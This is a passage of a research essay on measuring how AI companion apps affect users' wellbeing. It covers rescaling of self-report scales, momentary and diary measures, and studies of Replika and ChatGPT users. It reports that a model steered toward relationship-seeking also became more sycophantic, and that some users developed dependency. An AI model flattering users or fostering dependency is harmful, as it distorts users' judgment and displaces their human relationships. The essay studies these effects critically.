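The median recalibration was 0.23 SD in studies shorter than a month and 0.22 SD in studies longer than a year. This gives no support to the idea that recalibration builds up steadily over time, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

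Because these figures leave out the direction of rescaling, a researcher cannot conclude from them that rescaling usually hides harm. It could just as well hide improvements, as it did for Howard's trainees.

### What patients say about their answers

Interviews show more clearly how a person's standard changes. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 studies in which researchers interviewed patients about this. In one, people with cancer explained their answers before and after radiotherapy. Before radiotherapy, they mostly compared themselves with how they had been before the cancer. Afterwards, some compared themselves with how they had been in the first weeks of treatment, or with other patients. The comparison changed in 152 of 342 pairs of answers.

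In another study, more than half of the 28 stem cell transplant recipients had changed their idea of a good quality of life. Some now called theirs good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. Slightly more than half had also changed their priorities, caring less about work, money and a tidy house and more about family and friends. The companion user in the table moved in the opposite direction through the same mechanism.

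All 14 research teams inferred that response shift had occurred, but they had set out to study it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Within the studies, it was far from universal. When one team asked 65 cancer patients to explain their new ratings of their earlier fatigue, 51 gave no sign of a shift. Of the other 14 patients, 11 now thought they had been less tired than they first reported on at least some questions, and 6 thought they had been more tired (3 said both).

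In 10 of the 14 studies, the researchers noted other possible explanations. Some patients had forgotten how they had felt, and some wanted to present themselves as coping. Many struggled to put into words whether their idea of quality of life had changed, and reconceptualisation was especially hard to tell apart from reprioritisation. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues concluded that none of these explanations ruled out response shift, but they weaken the inference that it occurred.

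A group of men treated for prostate cancer may be the most useful case for the study of AI. They readily described their urinary, bowel and sexual problems when an interviewer asked, but left them out when they rated their health because they didn't think of them as health problems. A general question about health therefore failed to measure harm that they had noticed and could report. Someone who uses an AI companion might say that she rarely sees her friends any more if asked about it, but not consider it when she rates her wellbeing a 6.

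### Scale norming in life satisfaction

Healthy people may also shift their standards. Mark Fabian, a critic of the standard assumptions about life satisfaction scales, calls this "scale norming", where the points on a person's scale change meaning between surveys.

Fabian's argument starts from how difficult the question is. To rate her life, a person has to decide which parts of it count, rank it against other lives she might have had, and fit the result into about ten categories. She could do any of this differently a year later. She may think mostly about her business if she is surveyed at the end of the financial year, and mostly about her family if she is surveyed at Christmas. Someone who has risen from 7 to 8 and expects life to keep improving may also want to save the 9 and 10 for later, so she stretches her scale and keeps answering 8.

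One of his examples is a lottery in which New Zealand gives some visas to Tongans, with about one applicant in ten winning. The economist Steven Stillman and his colleagues surveyed winners and losers two to five years later and asked them to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. The migrants earned much more than the people who had stayed, yet placed themselves no higher. But they also said they stood 0.75 of a step higher than when they had lived in Tonga. The simplest explanation is that they had met richer people and raised their standard for each step. They could also have assumed, like the students on Ross's course, that such a big move must have improved their position.

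Fabian also cites two long-running surveys. In Germany, people rated their satisfaction now and a year earlier. Their ratings of the earlier year correlated only 0.5 with the answers they had given at the time. In Britain, people said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year ago, and this correlated only 0.22 with their answers on the scale. Low correlations are to be expected if people's scales change, because a person can correctly say that life has improved while giving it the same number.

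Other researchers, including Prati and Senik, have interpreted such gaps as memory errors. Noise in the answers could also explain them. When people answer the same life-satisfaction question twice within two weeks, their answers correlate only about 0.5 to 0.7. With that much noise, a correlation of 0.5 across a year is unsurprising even if people remember well and haven't changed how they use the scale. The British correlation is lower, but it comes from a crude question with only three possible answers, so neither correlation is strong evidence for scale norming.

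Fabian's own experiment is better because he designed it to make bad memory a poor explanation. He asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their satisfaction today from 1 to 10, and gave the rating they would have given ten years ago. Someone who misremembers her life ten years ago should make the same mistake in the drawing and in the rating. If the line climbs steeply while the two ratings are the same, the mismatch has some cause other than bad memory, and a changed scale would explain it.

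Fabian counted 82 people who drew a large change that barely appeared in their ratings, and another 98 whose line went in the opposite direction to their ratings. Together the two groups made up 13.6% of the sample. He accepts that this doesn't prove scale norming, since he never asked people what the points on their scales meant. Some may need a very large change before they move up a point. Carelessness seems likely to explain at least some of the second group, although he thinks the group was too large for carelessness to explain all of it.

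Even if all 180 had changed their scales, about 86% of people showed no clear sign of it over ten years. The rest could still distort estimates of small effects. If 13.6% of a sample became two points more lenient, the average rating would rise by 0.27 points. On a scale with an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.10 SD is only 0.2 points. A rise of 0.27 requires all of them to shift in the same direction, which is more likely if the same product is changing their standards.

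## The view that wellbeing should be measured in the moment

Advocates of momentary measurement would repeatedly ask the companion user only how she feels right now and add up the answers themselves, instead of asking her to sum up her life. They could then detect a slow decline even if she overlooked it, because they, rather than she, would compare March with September.

### Experienced and remembered utility

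The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the best-known case for this approach. He distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. In 1999 he argued that researchers should build a measure of happiness up from the moments. If u is how someone feels during a stretch of time and t is how long the stretch lasts, then

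total utility = u₁t₁ + u₂t₂ + u₃t₃ + …

By this rule, an extra moment of pain always makes an episode worse, and a pain that lasts twice as long is twice as bad.

People don't remember episodes as the sum of their moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people saw discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the first adds up to 15 and the second to 19. This fits what psychologists call the peak-end rule, that people judge an episode largely by its worst and last moments. The average of those two ratings is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one. A combination of the worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration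 explained only another 3%.

To test whether people would act on such memories, the team had 32 male students put a hand in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for a minute. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water by about a degree, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. He turned a dial throughout each trial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. The readings after a minute were nearly the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), and they fell by 2.65 on average during the extra 30 seconds.

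The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Most knew it had lasted longer, but they remembered it as less uncomfortable overall. Among the 11 students whose discomfort had hardly dropped at the end, 5 chose the long trial and 6 the short one. The peak-end rule predicts this near-even split, because the worst and last moments were about as bad in both trials for these students.

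Patients remember real medical procedures in a similar way. In an earlier study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, patients rated their pain every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad patients later judged them to be. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the camera rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the ending milder. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9, a difference of about 0.2 SD.

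Patients in this trial also seem to have remembered their pain better than the peak-end rule suggests. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain at the end and only 0.10 with duration. Patients remembered fairly well how intense the pain had been, but their ratings barely reflected how long it lasted.

Neglect of duration is a serious problem for anyone looking for slow harm. If the companion user's evenings have been slightly duller for a year, she has no terrible moment to remember, and the harm lies almost entirely in how long this has lasted. But a finding about a half-hour procedure may not apply to a year with a chatbot, and Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that people always neglect duration.

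### Why people answer from beliefs about themselves

When people rate their feelings over a long period, they may rely on beliefs about themselves rather than memories of the period. Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed that people base their answers on whatever comes to mind easily. If a researcher asks the companion user how she feels now, she can consult the feeling. If he asks about yesterday, she can recall what happened. If he asks about the last few months, there is too much to recall, so she relies on a general belief about herself, such as that she is a cheerful person.

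The best evidence for this comes from how long people take to answer. Robinson and Barrett (2009) explain in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* that people answer more slowly as the period they are asked about grows from a moment to a few weeks, as if they were collecting memories and adding them up. Beyond a few weeks, they get slightly faster. They take about as long to rate their emotions over the last few years as over the last few months, which would be odd if they were still going through their memories.

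Robinson and Barrett also asked students to rate, as quickly as they could, how much they generally felt each of 60 emotions. Students with high self-esteem reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, and this pattern was stronger in their fast answers than in their slow ones. Speed made no such difference when students rated how they felt at that moment. The three studies were small (69, 37 and 44 students), but the results fit the idea that quick answers about long periods come from beliefs.

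This suggests another explanation for the companion user's second 6. She may have repeated what she believes about herself without checking, rather than adapted or changed her scale. If she also believes that the app is good for her, that belief could raise her rating whether or not it is true. The WHO-5 questionnaire is probably less vulnerable to this than the usual life-satisfaction question, because it asks about the past two weeks, a period short enough for people to use their memories, while "these days" doesn't specify a period.

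### From prompts to an average

Experience sampling, which health researchers call ecological momentary assessment, prompts people to report on a schedule. In *Affect in response to stressors and coping strategies*, a study of people with borderline personality disorder, each participant chose 12 hours of the day when they expected to be awake and active. The researchers divided these into six two-hour blocks and programmed a handheld device to prompt the participant at one random moment in each block. Random timing covers the whole day and makes it hard for people to prepare for a prompt.

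A prompt takes only a minute or two to answer. For *Understanding Environmental and Contextual Influences of Physical Activity During First-Year University*, researchers sent students seven prompts a day for five days. They asked "What are you currently doing?", where the student was and who else was there, and then asked about feelings. The mood items in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* are 11 statements such as "I feel cheerful" and "I feel lonely". Researchers must also decide whether to ask how happy someone was just before the prompt or over the whole time since the last one. Asking about the whole interval captures more events, but the answers then depend a little on memory.

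A single answer says little about someone's life, because moods go up and down all day. Averages are much steadier. If s is the standard deviation of one person's momentary answers and n is how many she gives, the typical error in her average is

s / √n

Suppose the companion user rates her happiness from 0 to 100 and her answers have a standard deviation of 15. With six prompts a day for a week, her average has a standard error of 15/√42, or about 2.3 points. The difference between two such weeks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a fall from 60 to 50 would be easy to detect. The real error would be larger, because moods a few hours apart tend to be similar and because either week might have been unusual. Researchers can reduce the effect of unusual weeks by spreading several bursts of prompts over a year.

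Repeated answers also let researchers separate a person's own ups and downs from lasting differences between people. In this invented example, two users of a companion app each rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 on two evenings.

| | Minutes on the app | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user, shorter evening | 100 | 65 |
| Heavy user, longer evening | 140 | 55 |
| Light user, shorter evening | 10 | 35 |
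| Light user, longer evening | 50 | 25 |

The heavy user averages 120 minutes on the app and a loneliness score of 60, and the light user averages 30 minutes and a score of 30. A researcher who compared only these averages would find that people who use the app more are lonelier. But subtracting each woman's own average from her answers shows that both are 5 points less lonely than usual when they use the app for 20 minutes more than usual. Lonely people may use the app more, and it may still relieve their loneliness for an evening. Neither pattern proves causation, but surveying each woman only once could not have revealed the second pattern.

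To study change over months, researchers can also give each person her own starting level and her own trend:

answer = (average start + her difference from it) + (average trend + her difference from it) × time + noise

A participant's personal starting level accounts for the difference if she has always rated her mood generously. But if she becomes more generous over the year, the resulting rise in her personal trend will be indistinguishable from an improvement in her mood.

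### Reconstructing yesterday

Prompting people all day is expensive and annoying, so Kahneman and four colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as having breakfast or commuting, and write a private diary of them. According to *As cold as a fish?*, a study of personality and daily mood that used the method, this is meant to stop people from concentrating on the most memorable events.

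Participants then report when each episode began and ended, what they were doing, and how they felt. In the version that the Harvard School of Public Health describes, people rate four positive and eight negative feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Researchers can weight each rating by the episode's length to calculate something close to Kahneman's total utility.

Suppose the companion user is awake for 16 hours a day. She used to spend two of them having dinner with friends and rated her happiness at those dinners 5. Now she spends those two hours on the app and rates them 4. The rest of her day is the same, so her average happiness falls by 1 × 2/16, or about 0.13 points. She might never describe such a small drop as a loss, since she enjoys both kinds of evening. But the diary also shows that she no longer spends those two hours with friends, which she can report accurately even if she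 has stopped minding.

The method's inventors tried it on 909 employed women and found that the results closely matched earlier findings from experience sampling. This suggests that the method works for averages across a large group, but it doesn't show that one woman's diary would match the answers she gave in the moment.

### Trouble with repeated questions

People often report feeling worse the first time researchers ask them than they do later. They may really be improving, so Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, randomly assigned people to start answering on different dates. One experiment followed law graduates and their partners around the bar exam. Most of the graduates kept a diary from five weeks before the exam until a week after it. A smaller group answered for the first time a week after the exam, when they were typically on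 holiday. They reported morning anxiety 0.84 SD higher than the graduates who had been keeping the diary did.

This bias can seriously distort estimates of change. In the team's second experiment, students reported 0.18 SD fewer physical symptoms the day after an exam than the day before. If the researchers had first surveyed them the day before the exam, they would have estimated a drop of about 0.52 SD.

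Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) recruited people online on a single day and randomly assigned them to start earlier or later. In an analysis of 1,856 of them, newcomers reported more anxiety than people who had already answered once (0.33 SD), but almost the same vigour (0.04 SD). *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combined seven experience-sampling studies and found only negligible effects, with average differences between −0.05 and 0.14 SD. The effect seems real for negative feelings in some settings, but nobody has fully explained when it occurs. It would make a companion app look better than it is in a simple before-and-after study, because users would seem less anxious after a week even if the app did nothing. To avoid this, researchers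 can compare users with a control group that answered equally often, or discard everyone's first day.

Asking people how they feel may also change how they feel, an effect researchers call measurement reactivity. Someone who has to rate her loneliness six times a day may start to think about it more. Shrout and colleagues tested this by having students rate their roommates as well as themselves. Both sets of ratings started high, which they took as a sign that the students' own feelings hadn't simply changed. Anvari and colleagues object that people partly project their own feelings onto others, so the roommate ratings don't rule out such a change.

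Missed prompts are a more ordinary problem, but they could matter more for AI products. *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion* followed people for 12 months with prompts that expired after 10 minutes, and tested whether stress, mood, sleep and phone use predicted which prompts people answered. Suppose the companion user spends half her evenings with friends, where her mood is 80, and half alone, where it is 50. Her true average is 65. If she answers 50% of prompts when she is with friends and 90% when she is alone, researchers will calculate an average of about 61. If she later spends more of her evenings chatting with the app on her phone, she will also see more of the prompts, so the app would change both her mood and which moments researchers sample.

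Rescaling can affect momentary ratings too. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* points out that words such as "moderately" make people compare themselves with a standard, which could be other people, how they felt at the last prompt, or how happy they usually are. The last of these comparisons would hide a slow decline. If a person's usual mood falls along with her current mood, she will keep answering that she feels about average, however many prompts she receives. Momentary measurement deals well with faulty memory and self-beliefs but does much less to correct for a changing standard.

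### A month with a warmer or colder AI

In a trial with 2,028 UK adults, Kirk and colleagues collected ratings after each conversation, answers to weekly questions, and wellbeing questionnaires at the start and end. The trial is one of the best tests so far of how people's reactions to AI change with repeated use.

The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to a language model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, by joking, expressing feelings, claiming experiences of its own and showing an interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five versions of the model, with the vector multiplied by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers chose steering over written instructions because users can often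 persuade a chatbot to drop its instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" hardly changed the behaviour of the strongly steered models.

However, steering the model toward stronger relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so participants with a warm AI probably got more flattery as well.

The team also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session with the AI and a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between them are only suggestive.

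After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking AI was rated 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking AI and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding one. A moderately relationship-seeking version was the most popular overall.

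People who discussed personal matters also rated their mood just before and after each conversation. Averaged over the month, the warm AI left them 2.5 points more positive than the cold AI did. This lift faded by 0.12 points per session with the warm AI and fell slightly with the cold AI, though the drop with the cold AI could be due to chance. These ratings cover only the minutes around a conversation, so an AI that briefly cheered people up but left them lonelier at bedtime could still do well on this measure.

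Participants' attachment to the AI developed differently. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again, because people can go on wanting things they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly as "separation distress", by asking participants each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm AI. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and rose faster the warmer the AI was. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

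The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because most of it came in the last week. The conversations stopped only until Monday on the first three Fridays, but on the last Friday they ended for good. Participants were then answering the same question about a bigger loss, so their distress could have risen even if their attachment hadn't.

The researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. Still, many people are polite to machines, and the share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions. Participants with a warm AI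 were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, which is a stronger sign of wanting.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each person. They found that 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. Another 45.2% increased in both, 18.1% decreased in both, and 13.8% liked it more while wanting it less. This classification uses only the direction of each trend, so even very small changes count, and the last-Friday problem affects it too. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person wants the AI more while liking it less. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm AI show this pattern, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. Most people who show it would probably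 have done so with either version.

After four weeks, none of this had produced a benefit on the wellbeing questionnaires. The difference between warm and cold AI was close to zero for emotional health and also for social health, which covers loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy (−0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, however, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Talking about their feelings may therefore not have harmed people, but it may have replaced conversations that would have helped them more.

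### Could rescaling explain the fading?

The warm AI's ratings may have fallen because participants enjoyed it less, as the adaptation model predicts, or because they enjoyed it just as much but raised their standard for a high rating.

The cold AI's ratings for engagingness rose, which shouldn't have happened if everyone had become stricter about everything. The same people also rated helpfulness at the same moment on the same kind of scale, and those ratings stayed stable for both the warm and cold versions, with no difference between them. Helpfulness ratings did decline among people who discussed personal matters relative to those who discussed policy, perhaps because a chatbot runs out of useful advice on someone's problems. A general tightening also couldn't have shrunk the gap between the warm and cold versions, because an 11-point lead is still 11 points if every participant takes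 off 5. For the same reason, unusually high first answers could explain the result only if they were higher for the warm AI than for the cold one.

Another kind of rescaling fits the ratings better. Participants may have got bored with the survey and used less and less of the scale, so that high ratings drifted down towards the middle and low ratings drifted up. If the same difference in enjoyment came to produce only 4/11 as large a difference in ratings, the lead would fall from 11 points to 4 without any change in enjoyment. The stable helpfulness ratings don't count against this explanation, because the warm and cold AI had no gap in helpfulness that could shrink.

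But other gaps should then have shrunk too, and three did not, so people were evidently still willing to use the whole scale. Each week participants rated, again from 0 to 100, whether they saw the AI more as a tool or as a friend. People with a warm AI were about 14 points closer to "friend", and this gap did not change significantly over the month. The gap in separation distress between the warm and cold versions grew. The gap in reliance on the AI between people who discussed personal matters and those who discussed policy also grew, from about 7 points to 10.

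The remaining possibility is that the meaning of "engaging" changed in opposite directions in the two groups. People with a warm AI may have come to expect more from a conversation before calling it engaging, while people with a cold AI came to expect less. This would be treatment-induced rescaling, and the engagingness ratings can't rule it out. It is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the mood lift also faded, and people were rating themselves on that measure, not the AI. Real habituation probably accounts for most of the decline. To check, researchers could have asked both groups to rate the same recorded conversation in the first week and again in the last. If only people with a warm AI had rated it lower the second time, at least part of the fading would have come from a change in their standards.

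## The view that feelings alone cannot settle it

Suppose the companion user has answered hundreds of prompts honestly, her use of the scale hasn't changed, and on average she is as content as she was a year ago. She also sees her friends half as often. Some philosophers and economists would say she could still be worse off. She may be content only because she has given up wanting something she can't have. Or she may be wrong about how she feels, even at the moment a researcher asks.

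Many psychologists would reject the second possibility outright. In a 1987 textbook, Michael Argyle wrote, "If people say they are happy then they are happy." *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* points out that even Kahneman doubted only people's memory of their feelings.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

In *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster named the first problem after a fable. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. He thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Yet if policy should give people what they want, keeping the grapes from him does him no wrong. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive preferences.

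Elster's definition of adaptive preferences concerns only how a preference arises, not whether the thing a person wants or rejects is good for them. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that, for Elster, these preferences form unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

For the companion user, the order of events therefore matters. If her friends moved away and she then decided that they had always been dull, she is in the fox's position. If they still invite her out every Friday and she stays in because she prefers the app, she could still see them, so Elster's account doesn't apply. It could apply later, because friends who hear "no" often enough stop asking. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know when the invitations stopped as well as how content she is.

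The economist Amartya Sen, thinking of much worse deprivation, argued that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still rate herself as happy if she has learned to want only what is realistic and to "take pleasure in small mercies". He concluded that we should measure wellbeing by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, rather than by their happiness.

If the companion user could see her friends any evening but would rather not, she still has the capability to see them, and a follower of Sen would normally respect her decision. Robeyns notes that this reasoning fails when a person wrongly believes that an option is unavailable to her, or that she ought not to take it.

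Martha Nussbaum discusses the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) and is more willing to say what people need. Her list of central capabilities includes being able to live with and care about others. She calls a preference adaptive if someone doesn't want an item on the list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. The companion user is probably not oppressed, but picking up her phone every evening without thinking about it could well be an unreflective habit.

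Serene Khader, another philosopher, proposed a narrower test. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if we think they wouldn't have formed it in good conditions. Preferring to see nobody for months might meet the first condition, but preferring dinner with friends once a week instead of twice probably wouldn't.

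Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion apps for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. One of them, a woman aged 18 to 24 who was married or living with a partner, described something close to this case. She no longer saw the need for a circle of friends. "I feel like Replika is enough for me," she said of the popular companion app. She said that she had tried to put human connection first, but it never really worked and she ended up in bed chatting with Replika. She may simply like a quiet life, but this sounds more like the fox, who tried to reach the grapes before he decided against them. She also credited Replika with teaching her to think before making decisions, so she had gained something too.

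### Wrong about the present moment

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* (2007) that people can be seriously mistaken about their own feelings, and that moods are especially easy to miss. In one of his examples, you stop noticing a refrigerator's whining motor after a while. When it cuts out, you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling your afternoon.

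Fred Feldman, another philosopher, disagrees with this description. He thinks the whine wasn't part of your experience until it changed as the motor slowed down, so there was no unnoticed unpleasantness before that. The obvious reply is that people rarely feel relief unless something has been bothering them.

Haybron's worry applies to the measures preferred by researchers who study momentary feelings. In *Feeling bias in the measurement of happiness* (2007), he asks how researchers should change or supplement the ratings in the day reconstruction method to capture people's emotional condition. A woman who has been slightly tense for months might rate breakfast, work and dinner as pleasant because her tension isn't tied to any one of them.

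Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), arguing that people make large mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect carefully. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely tries to work out whether he is, and finds no anger. He thinks he is usually wrong in such situations: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect."

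*The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* discusses readers whose minds wander without their realising it. A prompt at the right moment would presumably make such a reader notice. Schwitzgebel's mistake is harder to fix than this ordinary inattention, because he missed his anger even when his wife prompted him.

If he is right, the companion user could report that she is content while she is a little lonely, and even a thousand prompts might not reveal it. But his argument rests mostly on examples that readers have to recognise from their own lives. Many of his questions are also harder than the ones in surveys. It is much harder to say whether joy is located in the head or the chest than whether one is having a nice evening.

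These errors may also matter less for research on change, because a constant error cancels out when a researcher compares the companion user's answers over time. Her errors would hide a decline only if she overlooked more tension as the months went on. That is plausible for a mood that builds gradually, but neither philosopher has measured whether it happens.

### What researchers could record instead

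People persuaded by these arguments want evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgment of her own life. The options differ in how much they still rely on her.

| Measure | Does she use a rating scale? | Does she report it herself? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of friends met in person last week | No | Yes | Whether the meetings were any good |
| Time-use diary | No | Yes | Feeling alone in company |
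| Hours of sleep | No | Yes, unless a device records them | Why she slept badly |
| Report by a friend or relative | No, but the friend usually does | No | Whatever she hides from them |
| Phone-sensor data, such as location and calls | No | No | Who was with her, and how close they are |
| Language in her posts or messages | No | Not in answer to a question | Whatever she doesn't write about |

The first two avoid the rescaling problem, because a count of dinners doesn't change just because she has become more generous in her ratings. Forgetting or embarrassment can still distort her answers. The question should also specify meetings in person, in case she counts the chatbot as company.

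Phone sensors don't rely on her memory, but a phone that spends three hours in a restaurant could belong to a diner or a waiter. Sleep is also ambiguous, since people may sleep longer because they are rested and unhurried or because they are depressed.

Friends and relatives may notice what she doesn't, as Schwitzgebel's wife did. One man in Yuan and colleagues' interviews said his family and friends complained about how much he used chatbots. Such complaints could be an early warning, or they could reflect a dislike of chatbots. Another user in the same study reported mostly negative reactions when trying to introduce other people to chatbots. Informants' standards can also drift, and friends who now see her less often are in a worse position to judge how she is doing.

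### A year of Reddit posts either side of Replika

The larger part of Yuan and colleagues' study analyzed language. They searched a Reddit forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They then collected these people's posts from across Reddit for the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

The team compared Replika users with three other groups, drawn from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and forums about films and cute animals. People choose whether to use Replika, so the groups differed from the start. To reduce this problem, the team used the activity, vocabulary and signs of distress in each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people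 in each comparison group.

Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide estimated what share of a person's posts resembled them. The team then used a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among matched users)

Lonely language among Replika users rose by 91% relative to chatbot users, 106% relative to voice-assistant users and 63% relative to the general group. Suicidal language rose by 52%, 28% and 38% relative to the same groups. Because such language is rare, these large percentages represent small absolute changes. In the team's regression, lonely language rose by only about half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups.

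Lonely language hardly changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in the three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47), so most of the gap between Replika users and the others comes from the others sounding less lonely. Replika may have kept its users from recovering in the same way. But the matching could also have produced this pattern, because it favoured people who had sounded as lonely as Replika users in the first year, and people picked for an unusually bad year tend to have a better one next. The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because it rose among Replika users (by 0.12) while falling in the other groups (by 0.10 to 0.19).

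Matching people on their past also can't account for new events. A recent breakup, for example, may lead someone both to download Replika and to write lonelier posts.

Language is also an indirect measure of a person's feelings. Someone who joins a forum about AI companions has a new place to talk about loneliness, so they may mention it more without feeling lonelier. Replika users also scored 10% to 13% higher than the comparison groups on "interpersonal focus". Measures of this kind usually count pronouns, so users who call their Replika "she" could score higher without spending more time with other people.

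The Reddit users never rated their own wellbeing for the study, so it can't show whether those who wrote lonelier posts would have told a researcher they were fine.

### Three million ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI could compare traces with self-reports. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any human reading them. Five classifiers screened for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If one detected a theme, more specific classifiers checked for details, such as whether the user asked for support or ChatGPT used a pet name.

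The team focused on ChatGPT's voice mode. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. A pop-up survey in November 2024 received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users.

The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, and power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. Their conversations differed more. Some classifiers, including the one for pet names, flagged power users' conversations more than twice as often. A researcher with only the survey would have underestimated the difference, although the people who chose to answer the pop-up survey may not have been typical.

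The team examined about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke in English, and even among them, emotional conversations were concentrated in a minority. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. Averages across all users would hide these few almost completely.

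Among about 400 people who had answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also sought support and expressed affection more often in their conversations. This suggests that people can describe their relationship with a chatbot fairly accurately. It doesn't show whether they can describe their wellbeing accurately, because the survey questions were mostly about ChatGPT and the classifiers only covered what people said to it.

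The team also followed power users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of emotional cues. Most people's lines were flat or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the rise. A fall is also hard to interpret. The companion user might confide in ChatGPT less because she feels better or because she has moved to another app, and the logs wouldn't show in either case that she had stopped seeing her friends.

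The same paper summarises a four-week trial that did include questions about friends. On average, the 981 people who completed it were less lonely at the end but also socialised less, the same pattern as the companion user. The loneliness questionnaire covers feelings, while the socialising one covers how many relatives and friends people hear from, confide in and can call on for help. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. Unusually negative first answers could also account for some of the drop in loneliness.

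Researchers have since recorded contact with people more often, with mixed results. Social contact rose when Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away, and the Character.AI panel tracked it too. But Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic model made people less satisfied with their social contact without detectably reducing it, which is the reverse of the companion user's case. Counting contact alone would have missed this effect, which researchers could find by asking people how satisfied they were.

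### Who decides what counts as a good life?

A researcher who treats fewer dinners with friends as a loss has to assume that friends are part of a good life. Khader limits this kind of assumption to basic flourishing, on which people from different cultures are more likely to agree. But a basic standard misses small harms, and the effects of AI products found so far are mostly small. A woman who goes from two dinners a week with friends to one, for example, is still well above any basic minimum.

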